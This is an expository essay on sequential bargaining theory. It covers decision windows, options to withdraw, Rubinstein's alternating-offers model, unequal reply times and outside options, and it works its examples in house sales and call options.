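# Waiting, deadlines and the right to withdraw in sequential bargaining

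## Moves, deadlines and the right to withdraw

In sequential bargaining, the parties move in turn and each sees the earlier moves. For example, a seller names a price and a buyer answers; an employer offers a job and a candidate replies; two traders agree to swap assets and one has to hand over an asset first. In the standard game theory model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties alternate offers over how to divide a sum whose size both know, and in the solution they agree at once. In practice people often take time to respond, and meanwhile prices change and new facts emerge. How long each party has for its move then determines who learns of these changes before choosing whether to go on.

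Suppose a seller offers an asset at 100 and lets the buyer answer now or next week. The asset is worth 104 to the buyer and 96 to the seller, so a sale at 100 gives each a gain of 4. If both values are certain to stay the same, the buyer gains 4 whether he accepts now or next week, so the extra week doesn't benefit him. If he prefers to have the gain earlier, he accepts now.

Now suppose that by next week the value will have risen or fallen by 16 for both of them, with equal chances. A buyer who accepts at once still gains 4 on average. A buyer who waits will buy if the asset is worth 120 to him, gaining 20, and refuse if it is worth 88, losing nothing. His average gain is 10, so being able to wait a week is worth 6 to him. The seller would have had 100 if he had accepted at once. If he waits, she ends the week with either 100 in cash or an asset worth 80 to her, an average of 90. Her loss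 of 10 exceeds his gain of 6 because, unless they agree on a lower price, half of the time the asset stays with her even though he values it more.

The asset itself need not change. The calculation is the same if a painting is either genuine or a copy and the buyer can have an expert examine it during the week. But waiting helps him only if the news could change his decision. If the asset will be worth either 107 or 101 to him, he buys in both cases, and waiting brings him the same average gain of 4 as buying today.

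### The terms

The buyer's week is a *decision window*, the time from when a party can first make a move until it loses the chance. During that week he holds an *option to withdraw*, the right but not the duty to complete a deal after seeing new information. *Optionality* is the value he gets from holding that right, which is 6 in the example.

Waiting also has two disadvantages. The first is that a payoff loses value to a party when it is delayed, and the *discount rate* is the rate of that loss per unit of time. At 1 per cent a week, an average gain of 10 next week is worth about 9.90 now. Theorists usually work with the discount factor, the fraction of a payoff's value that survives one period of delay. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) write the payoff from a share x agreed in period t as δᵗx, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient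 party.

*Lock-up cost* is what a party loses because it cannot use its assets while the deal is pending. It can be much larger than the cost of discounting, because it applies to the whole amount at stake, while discounting applies only to the gain. If the buyer has to set aside the full price of 100 for the week and could have earned 1 per cent on it elsewhere, he loses 1. Discounting his average gain of 10 at the same rate costs him only about 0.10. A seller who has to keep the asset ready for the buyer may also bear a lock-up cost.

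A *commitment* is a step that makes it impossible or costly to retreat from a demand or a deal. The buyer has an option only if the seller commits to keeping her offer open. If she can withdraw it, she will do so when the asset's value rises, since it is then worth 112 to her, and she will leave it open when the value falls and he no longer wants it. He would then gain nothing by waiting and would do better to accept at once.

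American contract law calls the seller's promise an option contract, which "limits the promisor's power to revoke an offer" (*Restatement (2d) 25, 45 and 87*, reproduced by Open Casebook). Courts were long unwilling to enforce such a promise when the other side had paid nothing for it. Katz (2004) explains in *The Option Element in Contracting* that the Uniform Commercial Code, the model commercial statute of the US states, now lets a merchant make a signed "firm offer" without payment, but for no more than ninety days.

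### The call option

Financial markets trade rights of this kind as call options. A call gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, up to an expiry date. The holder pays the seller a premium for this right. *An Introduction to Options*, an investor bulletin from the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives the example of a call on the shares of a company ABC with a strike price of $70, an expiry in December and a premium of $2.20 a share. The holder breaks even if the share price reaches $72.20. If it never rises above $70, she lets the call lapse and loses only the premium.

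Two weeks later in the same example, the share price is $80. Exercising the call would bring the holder $10 a share, but the call sells for $10.20. The extra 20 cents is the value of the remaining time. She may wait for a higher share price, but if the share is at $65 on the expiry date, the call will be worthless.

The buyer with a week to answer holds something very similar to a call option, with a strike price of 100, an expiry date next week and a premium of zero. Katz describes firm offers in the same way and says that a binding option allows its holder "to speculate at the offeror's expense". The premium on a traded call rises with the time to expiry and the volatility of the share. The same two factors make time to reply more valuable, though putting a price on that time takes a fuller model than this one. Katz also observes that sellers in ordinary securities markets do not make firm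 offers for free, because everyone there knows that the offer itself has a value. Bargainers outside those markets often give the other side time to reply without charging for it.

The OCC, the clearing house for listed options in the United States, distinguishes American-style options, which the holder can exercise at any time before expiry, from European-style options, which the holder can exercise only at expiry. A bargainer's window for answering normally works like an American-style option. He can answer on any day, so he also has to decide how long to keep watching before he answers.

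### Solving from the last move

To judge what an offer is worth, a party has to predict how the other side will respond. It can do this by *backward induction*, which means solving the game from its last move to its first. Osborne and Rubinstein introduce the idea with a two-move game. A competitor decides whether to enter a market that has only one firm, the incumbent. If she stays out, she gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If she enters, the incumbent chooses between a price war, which leaves both with 0, and cooperation, which gives each of them 2.

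Once the competitor has entered, the incumbent gets 2 from cooperating and 0 from a price war, so it cooperates. The competitor can work this out beforehand and enters, because she gets 2 from entering and only 1 from staying out. An advance announcement of a price war would not change her decision, since carrying it out would hurt the incumbent too.

A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, that are best replies to one another from every point of the game onward, including points the parties never reach. This means that a party could not gain by backing down from a threat when the time came to carry it out.

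The entry game also shows how commitment can help a player. Suppose the incumbent could bind itself to a price war before the competitor decides whether to enter. The competitor would get 0 by entering and 1 by staying out, so it would stay out, and the incumbent would get 5 instead of 2. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the threat of a price war is reasonable only if the incumbent cannot reconsider. Being able to reconsider therefore lowers the incumbent's payoff by 3, even though nobody forces it to do so.

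The same method shows whether the seller in the first example should grant the week. If she does, she will have 90 on average, because at the end of the week the buyer will take the asset if its value has risen and refuse it if its value has fallen. If she insists on an answer today, she will have 100, because the buyer will accept a gain of 4 rather than get nothing. She therefore insists. The buyer may threaten to walk away unless he gets his week, but the threat is empty because, when he has to choose, walking away would mean giving up 4.

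People do not always act as backward induction predicts. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue, and each decision to continue costs the player who makes it $1 and gives the other $2. With three turns each, both would finish with $3 if neither ever stopped. Under backward induction, the first player stops immediately and both get nothing, because the player with the last turn would stop, so the player before would also stop, and so on back to the first turn. In experiments, people tend to continue for a while. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this partly to embarrassment at taking $1 at such a high cost to the other player, and partly to doubt about how the other player reasons. Two or three steps of backward induction seem a fair guide to what a careful bargainer does, but predictions that need many steps deserve more suspicion.

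### Three kinds of delay

A party's "stalling" can mean very different things, depending on whether an offer is on the table yet and whether anyone has accepted it.

A party that waits before making an offer may learn something in the meantime, but it gains no rights, and the other side has made no commitment and can make its own offer. Perry and Reny (1993), in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, model this by letting each player choose when to make an offer, with a fixed pause before the same player can make another. If the players can react arbitrarily quickly, they agree without delay, much as in Rubinstein's model. If reacting takes time, delay becomes possible in equilibrium, and the longest possible delay grows with the reaction time.

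When a buyer takes a week to answer an offer to sell at 100, the buyer already has a price, and if the seller is bound to it, the buyer has an option. The value of that option depends on the rules. An ordinary offer normally lapses when the other party rejects it or makes a counteroffer. Katz points out that an option contract stays open until its expiry date even then, so its holder can spend the week haggling for 95 and still buy at 100.

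A delay between agreeing to a deal and performing it gives each party time to reconsider whether going through with it is worthwhile, even though both have said yes. Katz takes up an old observation by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes that, at common law, a duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you will pay damages if you do not. On this view, anyone who has made a promise holds an option to buy their way out of it, at a strike price equal to the damages.

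Suppose the buyer agrees today to pay 100, with payment and delivery in a week, and the value to him then falls to 88. Completing the deal would now lose him 12. If leaving costs him only a deposit of 5, he leaves. If he would owe the seller full compensation of 20, he completes. If leaving costs nothing, his acceptance only gives him a week to decide. Whether an agreed deal contains an option to withdraw therefore depends on what it costs to leave. The seller faces a similar choice if the value rises.

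### Fixed expiry and restarting windows

When a deal requires moves from both parties, the way time is counted matters as much as the time allowed. In a sale, for example, the seller may first have to deposit the asset with an agent, and then the buyer must pay or withdraw.

Under a *fixed expiry*, the deal lapses at a set calendar time, so any time one party uses is lost to the next. Suppose the deal lapses at the end of day 7. The buyer has six days to watch the market if the seller makes her deposit at the end of day 1, but only one if she makes it at the end of day 6. In general, if the deal lapses after T days and the seller makes her deposit after t days, the buyer has T − t days, and the seller chooses t.

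The alternative is a window that restarts with each move. The buyer gets, say, three days from the deposit, whenever that comes. The seller can still keep him waiting for her move, but she cannot shorten the time he has for his own. However, the deal may end later, and its end date is less certain. A deal with n moves and a window of w days for each can last up to n × w days, and whoever has assets locked in it may have to leave them there for all that time.

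Many bargaining models do not represent this difference. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011), for instance, the deadline is a number of rounds. In such a model, a party uses one round per offer however long it thinks, so neither side can use up the other's time. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) instead sets a single deadline in continuous time and adds a random delay to the transmission of each offer. Its players hold back early on, make and reject offers later, and agree late if they agree at all. They sometimes miss the deadline because a party that waits until the end to move cannot be sure that its move will arrive in time.

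A fixed expiry also makes it matter who moves last. Osborne and Rubinstein show that in a game with a known final round, where neither party loses anything by waiting for it, the party who makes the final proposal gets everything. When the limit is a time rather than a number of rounds, a party that waits until there is time for only one more offer may be able to make that offer itself. The other side may not know how much time is left. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), the proposer knows when the deadline has arrived and the respondent does not. The respondent's bargaining power comes from this confusion, because he may rationally reject a poor offer in the last period, which gives the proposer a reason to make a better one.

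Extra time cannot hurt someone deciding alone, apart from the cost of waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) considers a firm that can delay an unrecoverable expense while it waits for news about prices and costs. If the firm has no use for the delay, it can invest today. Extra time can hurt a bargainer, however, because the other party knows about it and acts on it. The incumbent with a chance to reconsider lost its threat, and the buyer who wanted a week found a seller unwilling to give it. When does having more time for one's own move help a bargainer, and when does it hurt?

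## Sharing a fixed surplus: why a slow reply costs its maker

In the first example, the buyer benefited from having time to reply because news could arrive before he answered. If no news can arrive, waiting only postpones the gain. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied this simpler case, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1.

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house sale. The seller would accept as little as £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over the £20,000 difference, which economists call the surplus. They can communicate only once a day, at 8.30 in the morning before work.

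Under Rubinstein's rules, the seller (player 1) names a price. If the buyer (player 2) accepts, the game ends. If he refuses, he makes a counteroffer the next morning, which she accepts or refuses, and they keep taking turns until one accepts. Past offers are not binding, and there is no last round. If the two never agree, neither gains anything.

Suppose the seller announces that she will never take less than £66,000. If the buyer believes her, his best reply is to pay it, because a gain of £4,000 is better than nothing. But she could have insisted on £55,000 or £69,000 with the same success, and he could have insisted on a price of his own. If we require only that each strategy be a best reply to the other at the start of the game, any price is possible.

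Subgame perfection rules out most of these threats. Suppose each day of delay reduces the value of both players' gains by a tenth, so that both discount factors are 0.9. (Real house buyers are far more patient, but this makes the arithmetic easier.) The buyer refuses £66,000 and offers £64,500 the next morning. The seller accepts, because she gains £14,500 at once, while holding out for £16,000 a day later is worth only £14,400 to her. The buyer gains £5,500 a day late, which was worth £4,950 to him when he refused, more than the £4,000 he would have gained by accepting her price. He therefore does better by refusing, and her announcement was an empty threat.

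### The division that both accept

To find a division that survives this test, let x be the share of the surplus that the seller keeps when she proposes, and y the share that the buyer keeps when he proposes. A proposer offers just enough to make the other player indifferent between accepting now and making a counteroffer one period later. When the seller proposes, the buyer can have 1 − x now or y a period later, so

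1 − x = δ₂y.

When the buyer proposes, the seller can have 1 − y now or x a period later, so

1 − y = δ₁x.

The second equation gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting this into the first gives 1 − x = δ₂ − δ₁δ₂x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

With both discount factors at 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or 0.526. The seller asks for £60,526 and the buyer accepts on the first morning. His share is 0.474, which is what getting 0.526 a day later would be worth to him. If she asked for a share of 0.55 instead, he would refuse, and his counteroffer would give her 0.474 a day later. That is worth 0.426 now, so she would lose a tenth of the whole surplus.

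The equilibrium described by the two equations is the only one. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let m be the lowest share the seller gets in any equilibrium when she proposes, and M the highest share the buyer gets in any equilibrium when he proposes. If the buyer refuses her offer, he can get at most M a period later, so he accepts anything above δ₂M. Therefore m ≥ 1 − δ₂M. If the seller refuses his offer, she can get at least m a period later, so she rejects anything below δ₁m. Therefore M ≤ 1 − δ₁m. Together, the two inequalities show that m is at least (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). The same argument with "highest" and "lowest" exchanged shows that her highest share is no greater than this, so her highest and lowest shares are equal. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) covers the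 theory in full and proves all its results in detail; the corrected text is on Osborne's website.

Backward induction leads to the same division, although this game has no last move to start from. Suppose bargaining must stop after a fixed number of rounds. With one round, the seller makes the only offer and keeps everything. With two, the buyer makes the last offer and the seller keeps 0.1. With three rounds the seller keeps 0.91, and with four 0.181. The swings shrink as the number of rounds grows, and with fifty rounds she keeps 0.524, almost the same as with no limit. A known deadline therefore affects the division greatly when it is a few rounds away but very little when it is distant.

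A more patient bargainer gets a larger share. If the buyer's discount factor falls to 0.8 while the seller's stays at 0.9, the seller's share rises from 0.526 to 0.714. In Muthoo's extreme case, a buyer who desperately needs a house pays £69,000 to a seller who is in no hurry. Muthoo also points out that parties can change how much they lose by waiting before the bargaining starts. A union can build up a strike fund, and a firm can stockpile finished goods. Before confronting the miners' union, Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board store a year's worth of coal.

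### When one side needs longer to reply

So far, a counteroffer has taken each player one day. Now let player i need a time dᵢ to return with a counteroffer after refusing, and let a delayed payoff lose value to that player at the rate rᵢ. A payoff that arrives after the player's own reply time keeps a fraction e^(−rᵢdᵢ) of its value, so the two conditions become

1 − x = e^(−r₂d₂) y and 1 − y = e^(−r₁d₁) x.

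Solving them as before gives

x = (1 − e^(−r₂d₂)) / (1 − e^(−r₁d₁ − r₂d₂)).

When z is small, 1 − e^(−z) is very close to z. For short reply times, player 1's share is therefore approximately

r₂d₂ / (r₁d₁ + r₂d₂).

If the reply times are equal, they cancel, leaving r₂/(r₁ + r₂), the limit that Binmore and colleagues give for very short periods. If the discount rates are equal but the buyer needs three days to reply and the seller one, the seller gets three quarters of the surplus and the house sells for £65,000. It hardly matters who starts, since at a discount rate of 1 per cent a day the exact formula gives the seller 0.754 of the surplus if she makes the first offer and 0.746 if the buyer does.

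The buyer loses a quarter of the surplus by being slow to reply, even though neither of them ever waits. If he refuses her offer, he needs three days to make a counteroffer, while she needs only one day after refusing his. She would lose as much as he would from a three-day wait, but she can avoid it by offering him just enough to make him accept, and he will accept less because he needs longer to reply. If both needed three days, each would get half. With the original reply times, he would also get half if his discount rate were a third of hers, since the formula depends only on the product of rate and time.

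The buyer has to take these three days, perhaps because he is buying for a company whose board must approve every counteroffer, and being unable to reply sooner hurts him. A three-day decision window is different because it lets him reply at any time before it closes. With nothing to learn by waiting, he would reply at once, so a longer window would neither help nor hurt him.

Perfectly patient parties can also lose from a slow reply. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compare impatience with another reason to settle, the risk that negotiations break down. Muthoo gives the example of two firms bargaining over the returns from a new technology that an outsider may make obsolete. Suppose the risk is small and the same every day, and a breakdown would leave both firms with nothing. A firm that needs three days to make a counteroffer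 then runs three times as much risk by refusing an offer as a firm that needs one day, so it again ends up with about a quarter of the returns.

### What immediate agreement depends on

In this model, nobody gains by waiting. That conclusion depends on several premises, the first being that the players know each other's preferences. The seller can calculate the least attractive offer the buyer will accept only because she knows his top price and how much he loses from delay. If she had to guess, she could learn something from a refusal, and he might delay on purpose to show that his top price is low.

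The surplus must also not grow, because if it could rise to £30,000 next month, both players might prefer to wait. It can shrink, and Binmore describes a method for solving that case. Finally, no news can arrive that would change what either player wants to do, as it could in the first example.

A less obvious assumption is that the players know what day it is and remember their own past offers. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) explains delay by dropping this assumption. Such forgetfulness is realistic when the "player" is an organisation whose staff share the same goals but struggle to keep one another informed.

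The outcome also depends on whether delay costs each player a fraction of their share, as discounting does, or a fixed amount. Rubinstein also considered players who each pay a fixed amount for every period without agreement, whatever their share. The player with the lower cost then has an overwhelming advantage. If a day's delay costs the seller £10 and the buyer £11, and the seller makes the first offer, she gets the whole £20,000. If the costs are reversed, she gets only £10. If the costs are equal and below the whole surplus, there are many equilibria, and when they are at most a third of it, some of these involve delay. This can happen because the division the players expect can depend on what has happened so far, so a player may refuse a reasonable offer, or avoid making one, because of what both expect to follow. Binmore and colleagues note that these delays need not disappear even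 when the time between offers becomes negligible. A lock-up cost resembles a fixed cost, since it depends on the amount set aside and not on how the parties divide the gain.

The last assumption is that the rules set when each player speaks. Binmore and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that a player who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait a full period before making a counteroffer. They respond by letting the period shrink towards zero, so that the timetable hardly restricts anyone. If both players have the same reply time, the advantage of going first disappears as the period shrinks, and two equally patient players split the surplus equally.

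The formula works less well when reply times are unequal. It depends only on the ratio of the two times, so a buyer who takes three seconds to reply when the seller takes one gets only a quarter of the surplus, even though he loses practically nothing by waiting that long. It is hard to believe that a real buyer would give up £5,000 for that reason.

If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both discount factors are above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because one round of delay costs less than the smallest concession a player could make. Binmore and colleagues consider this case unusual because they think people normally distinguish amounts of money more finely than discount factors. That seems doubtful for a house sale. At 5 per cent interest a year, a day's delay of the whole £20,000 costs less than £3. If the parties haggle in steps of £100, lost interest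 alone is far too small to determine the price. The formula is more convincing when delay is expensive, as when it means paying rent on a temporary home or losing output in a strike.

### Choosing when to speak

Perry and Reny let players choose when to make offers, requiring only a fixed pause between offers by the same player. When players can react quickly, the outcome is still like Rubinstein's and no surplus is wasted, so his result does not require strict turns. When players react slowly, agreement can be delayed and part of the surplus lost, whereas in the alternating-offers game with discounting, slow replies change only how the players divide the surplus.

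The economist Lones Smith thinks this freedom does not go far enough. In Rubinstein's game, only the player whose turn it is can speak, so refusing an offer always destroys part of the surplus. Smith (1998), in *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, calls this a "temporal monopoly". Two people who can deal only with each other have a monopoly on both sides. Rubinstein's rules turn it into a series of one-sided monopolies, each lasting one period, which makes a unique solution possible. Smith argues that Perry and Reny's fixed pause keeps the same feature on a smaller scale.

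If this monopoly were the main force in bargaining, people would compete to make the first offer. Smith observes that they often wait for the other side to name a figure instead. Ken Binmore had defended the model by arguing that bargainers do alternate offers, whether over a loaf of bread in a bazaar or a skyscraper in Manhattan. Smith rejects this defence by appealing to a principle that Rubinstein himself had argued for, that a model should capture how the players understand their own situation. People may well alternate offers without thinking that each refusal loses them a noticeable part of the gain.

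The objection applies directly to unequal reply times. The seller got three quarters because the buyer could not speak for three days after refusing. If the buyer's board really meets only every third day, the seller has such a monopoly and can use it. If he can phone whenever he likes, she has none, and his habit of taking three days should cost him far less than £5,000.

In *Aspirational Bargaining*, Smith and Stacchetti (2005) model bargaining without the monopoly. Time is continuous, and either player may make an offer at any moment. The other must accept or refuse at once, and may then make a counteroffer immediately. Refusing no longer forces a delay, and there are infinitely many subgame perfect equilibria instead of one. According to Smith, any division of the surplus is possible.

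Smith and Stacchetti study only equilibria in which the players' behaviour depends on their aspirations, meaning the payoffs they currently expect. In these equilibria, delay is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. Suppose that the seller and the buyer each expect a gain worth £8,000 today. Together they expect £16,000 of the £20,000 surplus, so they expect delay to cost them £4,000. The seller is willing either to wait or to make an offer only if making an offer also brings her £8,000. So if she now makes an offer that the buyer is certain to accept, she asks for £58,000, which gives her £8,000 and him £12,000. The buyer gets the whole saving from ending the delay, so each player would rather receive an offer than make one, whereas in Rubinstein's game the proposer has the advantage.

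Sometimes the other player refuses, which leaves the proposer worse off than before because the other player now expects at least what he has just turned down. If the proposer then makes another offer, it is more generous than the first. This looks more like ordinary haggling than an opening offer that the other side always accepts. Smith and Stacchetti also cite laboratory experiments from 1960 by Siegel and Fouraker, who concluded that a bargainer's strength may depend partly on his level of aspiration. These experiments support the idea that expectations matter, but they do not show that people follow this particular equilibrium.

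The model also casts doubt on the rule that patience brings a larger share. Suppose the seller becomes more impatient. For her expected payoff to stay the same, the buyer has to make offers sooner. He is then more often the one who concedes, so her average share of the surplus at agreement rises. She is no better off, because the comparison holds her expected payoff constant after discounting. The comparison also matches each old equilibrium with one of infinitely many new ones, and other matches could give a different result. Still, it shows that the usual link between patience and a larger share depends on rules that make a player wait after refusing, as well as on the players' preferences.

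## Who may walk away, and when

In the house sale, a buyer who refused an offer could only make a counter-offer. Real buyers can also buy a different house instead. An *outside option* is what a party gets by quitting the negotiation and dealing elsewhere. Suppose the buyer has found a second house that would bring him a gain of £6,000, or 0.3 of the £20,000 surplus in the first sale. Both discount factors are still 0.9, and he may leave right after refusing any offer.

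The second house does not lower the price of the first, which remains £60,526. The buyer already gets 0.474 by bargaining, because that is what his counteroffer is worth to him, and the second house would give him only 0.3. If he threatened to leave, the seller would know that he preferred to stay and make the counteroffer.

Now suppose the second house would bring him £12,000, or 0.6. If the seller offers less than that, he leaves, so she offers exactly 0.6 and the price falls to £58,000. In the equations, w stands for his outside option, and the condition 1 − x = δy becomes

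1 − x = max(w, δy),

while 1 − y = δx stays as it was. With w = 0.6, the seller keeps x = 0.4 when she proposes, and the buyer would keep y = 0.64 if he proposed. A counteroffer that brings him 0.64 tomorrow is worth 0.576 today, which is less than 0.6, so he really would leave if she offered him less.

According to the outside option principle, an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than continuing to bargain, and then its holder gets exactly what the option is worth. Binmore and colleagues credit the result to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton.

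Economists had often assumed instead that each side first gets the value of its outside option and the two then split the rest equally. An option of 0.3 would then give the buyer 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65, and the price would be £57,000. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, compared the two predictions in the laboratory and found that the outside option principle did well.

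Singh (1996), in *Nash Bargaining with the Option to Wait*, notes that the principle fails if events beyond the parties' control may break off the talks. In that case, splitting the rest is correct. Suppose both parties are perfectly patient but run a small daily risk that the sale will fall through, which would leave the buyer with 0.3 and the seller with nothing. The risk worries her more than him, so he gets about 0.65. The second house therefore helps him a good deal in the negotiation if chance may force him to leave, but not if he would have to choose to leave.

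### When the alternative is another negotiation

The second house had a fixed value, but often the alternative is to bargain with someone else, and its value then depends on how that negotiation would go. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller with two possible buyers. In each round she chooses one buyer to bargain with, and either she or that buyer is picked at random to propose a price.

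Suppose one buyer would pay up to £70,000 and the other up to £62,000, and the seller's minimum is still £50,000. If everyone is very patient, the principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at £62,000. If the second buyer would pay only £56,000, he makes no difference and the price is £60,000, halfway between £50,000 and £70,000.

Abreu and Manea show that the principle holds if the players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they may react to the past, subgame perfection allows any price from £60,000 to £70,000. The price can fall below £62,000 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after failing to agree with him, since that buyer then has little to fear from his rival. It can rise above £62,000 if the first buyer expects that refusing would delay his purchase while the seller bargained fruitlessly with the second.

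The principle holds again under two restrictions. After a failed negotiation with a buyer, his chance of getting the house relative to his rival's must not jump, and the seller must not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. Both seem reasonable for most house sales, though the second is less clearly so where a seller might gain from being seen to turn someone down.

### Leaving after one's own offer

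So far the buyer could leave only after refusing an offer, which always gave the seller a chance to keep him with a better one. Binmore and colleagues think this describes face-to-face bargaining. They contrast it with work by Avner Shaked on "high tech" markets, where people make binding deals quickly by telephone. In these markets a player can leave after the other side has refused his offer, which lets him announce that the offer is final. Shaked found several equilibria, and the other side believes the announcement in only some of them.

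To see why, suppose the buyer in the house sale again has an outside option of 0.6, but can leave only right after the seller refuses his offer. He can then take 0.6 or wait for her offer the next morning. Waiting is worthwhile only if he expects at least 0.667, since 0.9 × 0.667 is 0.6.

If both expect her to offer 0.63 the next morning, he leaves when she refuses his demand, so she gets nothing by refusing and has to accept even a demand for almost the whole surplus. If both expect her to offer 0.7, he stays, and she can safely refuse such a demand. Either expectation can be part of an equilibrium, and the rules don't determine which. When the seller makes the first offer, the buyer's share can be anything from 0.63 to 0.9, so the price is between £52,000 and £57,400. When he had the same second house but could leave only after refusing her offer, he paid £58,000.

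The option's value still matters. An option worth 0.3 again changes nothing, because even the ordinary share of 0.474 the next morning is worth 0.426 today. If the option is worth more than 0.81, he would always leave, because the most he could get the next morning is 0.9, which is worth 0.81 today.

*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* describes how a worker's expectations about future wages can move in a cycle. If he expects the firm only to match an outside offer in the next period, he is ready to quit now, so he can demand the entire surplus. One period earlier, he expects to get that surplus soon and would not quit, so he settles for somewhat less. The wage he can get is lower in each earlier period until it is close to the outside offer, when his threat to quit becomes credible again.

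*Opting out* (Sloof, 2004) reports an experiment comparing "bazaars", where only the player answering an offer can leave, with markets where the proposer can leave too. In theory, the first proposer gets much more if he can leave, because the other side can no longer threaten to delay agreement. The results agreed with the theory only after Sloof allowed for the many subjects who disliked unequal divisions.

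A player may also be able to stop bargaining for the night without leaving for good. In Singh's model, two players make rapid offers during the day but can postpone further bargaining until the next day. Nobody postpones in equilibrium, but the option helps the more patient player. If the daily discount factor is 0.9 for the seller and 0.8 for the buyer, the seller's share rises from 0.68 to 0.81. The option has this effect only if the players can commit to the pause, for example because they have to sleep.

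### Leaving because it costs too much to stay

A party with no outside option may still walk away if bargaining is expensive. In Cramton (1991), *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, the players discount future payoffs and pay for each day of talks, perhaps to hire an agent or a mediator. Only the buyer knows what the asset is worth to him. The seller makes the first offer, and the buyer may accept, leave, or wait as long as he likes before making a counteroffer.

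The seller can learn about the buyer's value from how long he waits, because a buyer who values the asset highly loses more from delay. If he waits long enough, she concludes that his value is low and accepts a lower price.

Cramton works out an example in which the asset is worth nothing to the seller and anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer, with all values equally likely. Both pay the same daily cost, which is large compared with the loss from discounting. The seller asks for 1/3. A buyer with a value above 2/3 accepts immediately. A buyer with a value between 1/3 and 2/3 waits and then offers half his value, which the seller accepts. A buyer with a value below 1/3 leaves at once, because proving that his value is low would cost him more than his half of the gain. Roughly a third of negotiations therefore end in immediate trade, a third in delayed trade and a third in no trade.

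This pattern requires both kinds of cost. With discounting alone, a buyer whose value is at least 3/4 accepts and the others wait, but nobody leaves. In an earlier model by Motty Perry with only a daily cost, trade happens immediately or never. Waiting costs every buyer the same in that model, so it cannot show that a buyer's value is low.

Buyers who leave do so at the start. They know the size of the gain and can foresee how the talks would go, so they have no reason to pay for a few days of bargaining before leaving. Cramton expects that some would leave later if both sides had private information. The total loss changes surprisingly little with the daily cost. With discounting alone, delay destroys 18.7 per cent of the possible gains. As the daily cost becomes very large relative to discounting, the loss rises only to 22.2 per cent, half from buyers leaving and half from the costs of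 bargaining.

High waiting costs can even help a seller who may leave as soon as the buyer fails to accept, because they make her threat to leave credible. If her costs were low, she would be tempted to stay after a refusal, and the buyer would know it. Cramton suggests that a seller might hire an expensive agent for this reason. Michael Horvath later found an error that affects the formulas for unequal costs, and Cramton published a correction in 1993. The exact cost levels at which the original article finds this benefit are therefore unreliable, but the reasoning is plausible.

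### Exit rights that hurt their holder

Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, shows that the right to leave can do harm when the buyer has private information. Under the outside option principle, by contrast, that right either helps its holder or makes no difference.

Suppose the house is worth either £70,000 or £58,000 to the buyer, and the seller does not know which. They are equally patient and can make offers quickly. If she knew his value, they would split the gain by agreeing on a price of £60,000 or £54,000. Since she does not, the low-value buyer can prove his value by waiting.

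The low-value buyer has to wait long enough that a high-value buyer would not copy him. A high-value buyer gains £10,000 if he pays £60,000 now, and £16,000 if he pretends to have a low value and pays £54,000 later. The wait must therefore reduce later gains to at most 62.5 per cent of their face value, since 0.625 × £16,000 is £10,000. After such a wait, the seller's £4,000 gain from the low-value buyer is worth at most £2,500 to her today.

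Now an investor offers to buy the house for £53,000 at any time. This gives the seller an outside option of £3,000, which is less than her £4,000 gain from selling to the low-value buyer. If she knew the buyer's value, the investor's offer would make no difference. But £3,000 today is better than £4,000 after the long wait, so she will no longer wait that long. The low-value buyer can make her wait only as long as a delayed gain keeps at least 75 per cent of its value, because £3,000 is 75 per cent of £4,000.

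A high-value buyer who also waited this shorter time would gain the equivalent of £12,000 today, so he is no longer certain to accept £60,000. The seller would have to cut her price to £58,000 to match that gain. She would lose £2,000 on the high-value buyer, while the quicker sale to the low-value buyer would be worth only £500 more to her.

In an earlier version, *The Effect of Outside Options on Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, Wickelgren explains that the seller's threat to sell to the investor is empty if the buyer can make one last offer as she leaves, because he will always offer more than the investor. Wickelgren adds that makers of specialised products might design them to be worth less to anyone else, even at some cost.

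The harm depends on the seller being unable to improve her offer while the buyer is silent. Cramton uses the same rule but admits that it is open to criticism, because a seller whose first offer has failed has good reason to make a better one.

A buyer's right to leave can likewise help the seller. In the usual model, the seller makes all the offers, does not know the buyer's value, and cuts her price after each refusal. Buyers foresee the cuts and wait, so even her first price has to be close to the lowest value a buyer might have. Simon Board and Marek Pycia showed in 2014 that even a tiny outside option for the buyer prevents this. Low-value buyers leave at once instead of waiting for a gain they will never get. Anyone who stays must have a high value, so the seller has no reason to cut her price.

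Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, found the opposite in the laboratory, where sellers earned less when buyers had an outside option. Low-value buyers did leave early, as predicted, but many sellers seemed unsure of this and cut their prices sharply after a refusal. Given those cuts, the remaining buyers were right to wait. When sellers could make only one offer, they set about the right price on average, so their difficulty was in predicting what would happen over several rounds.

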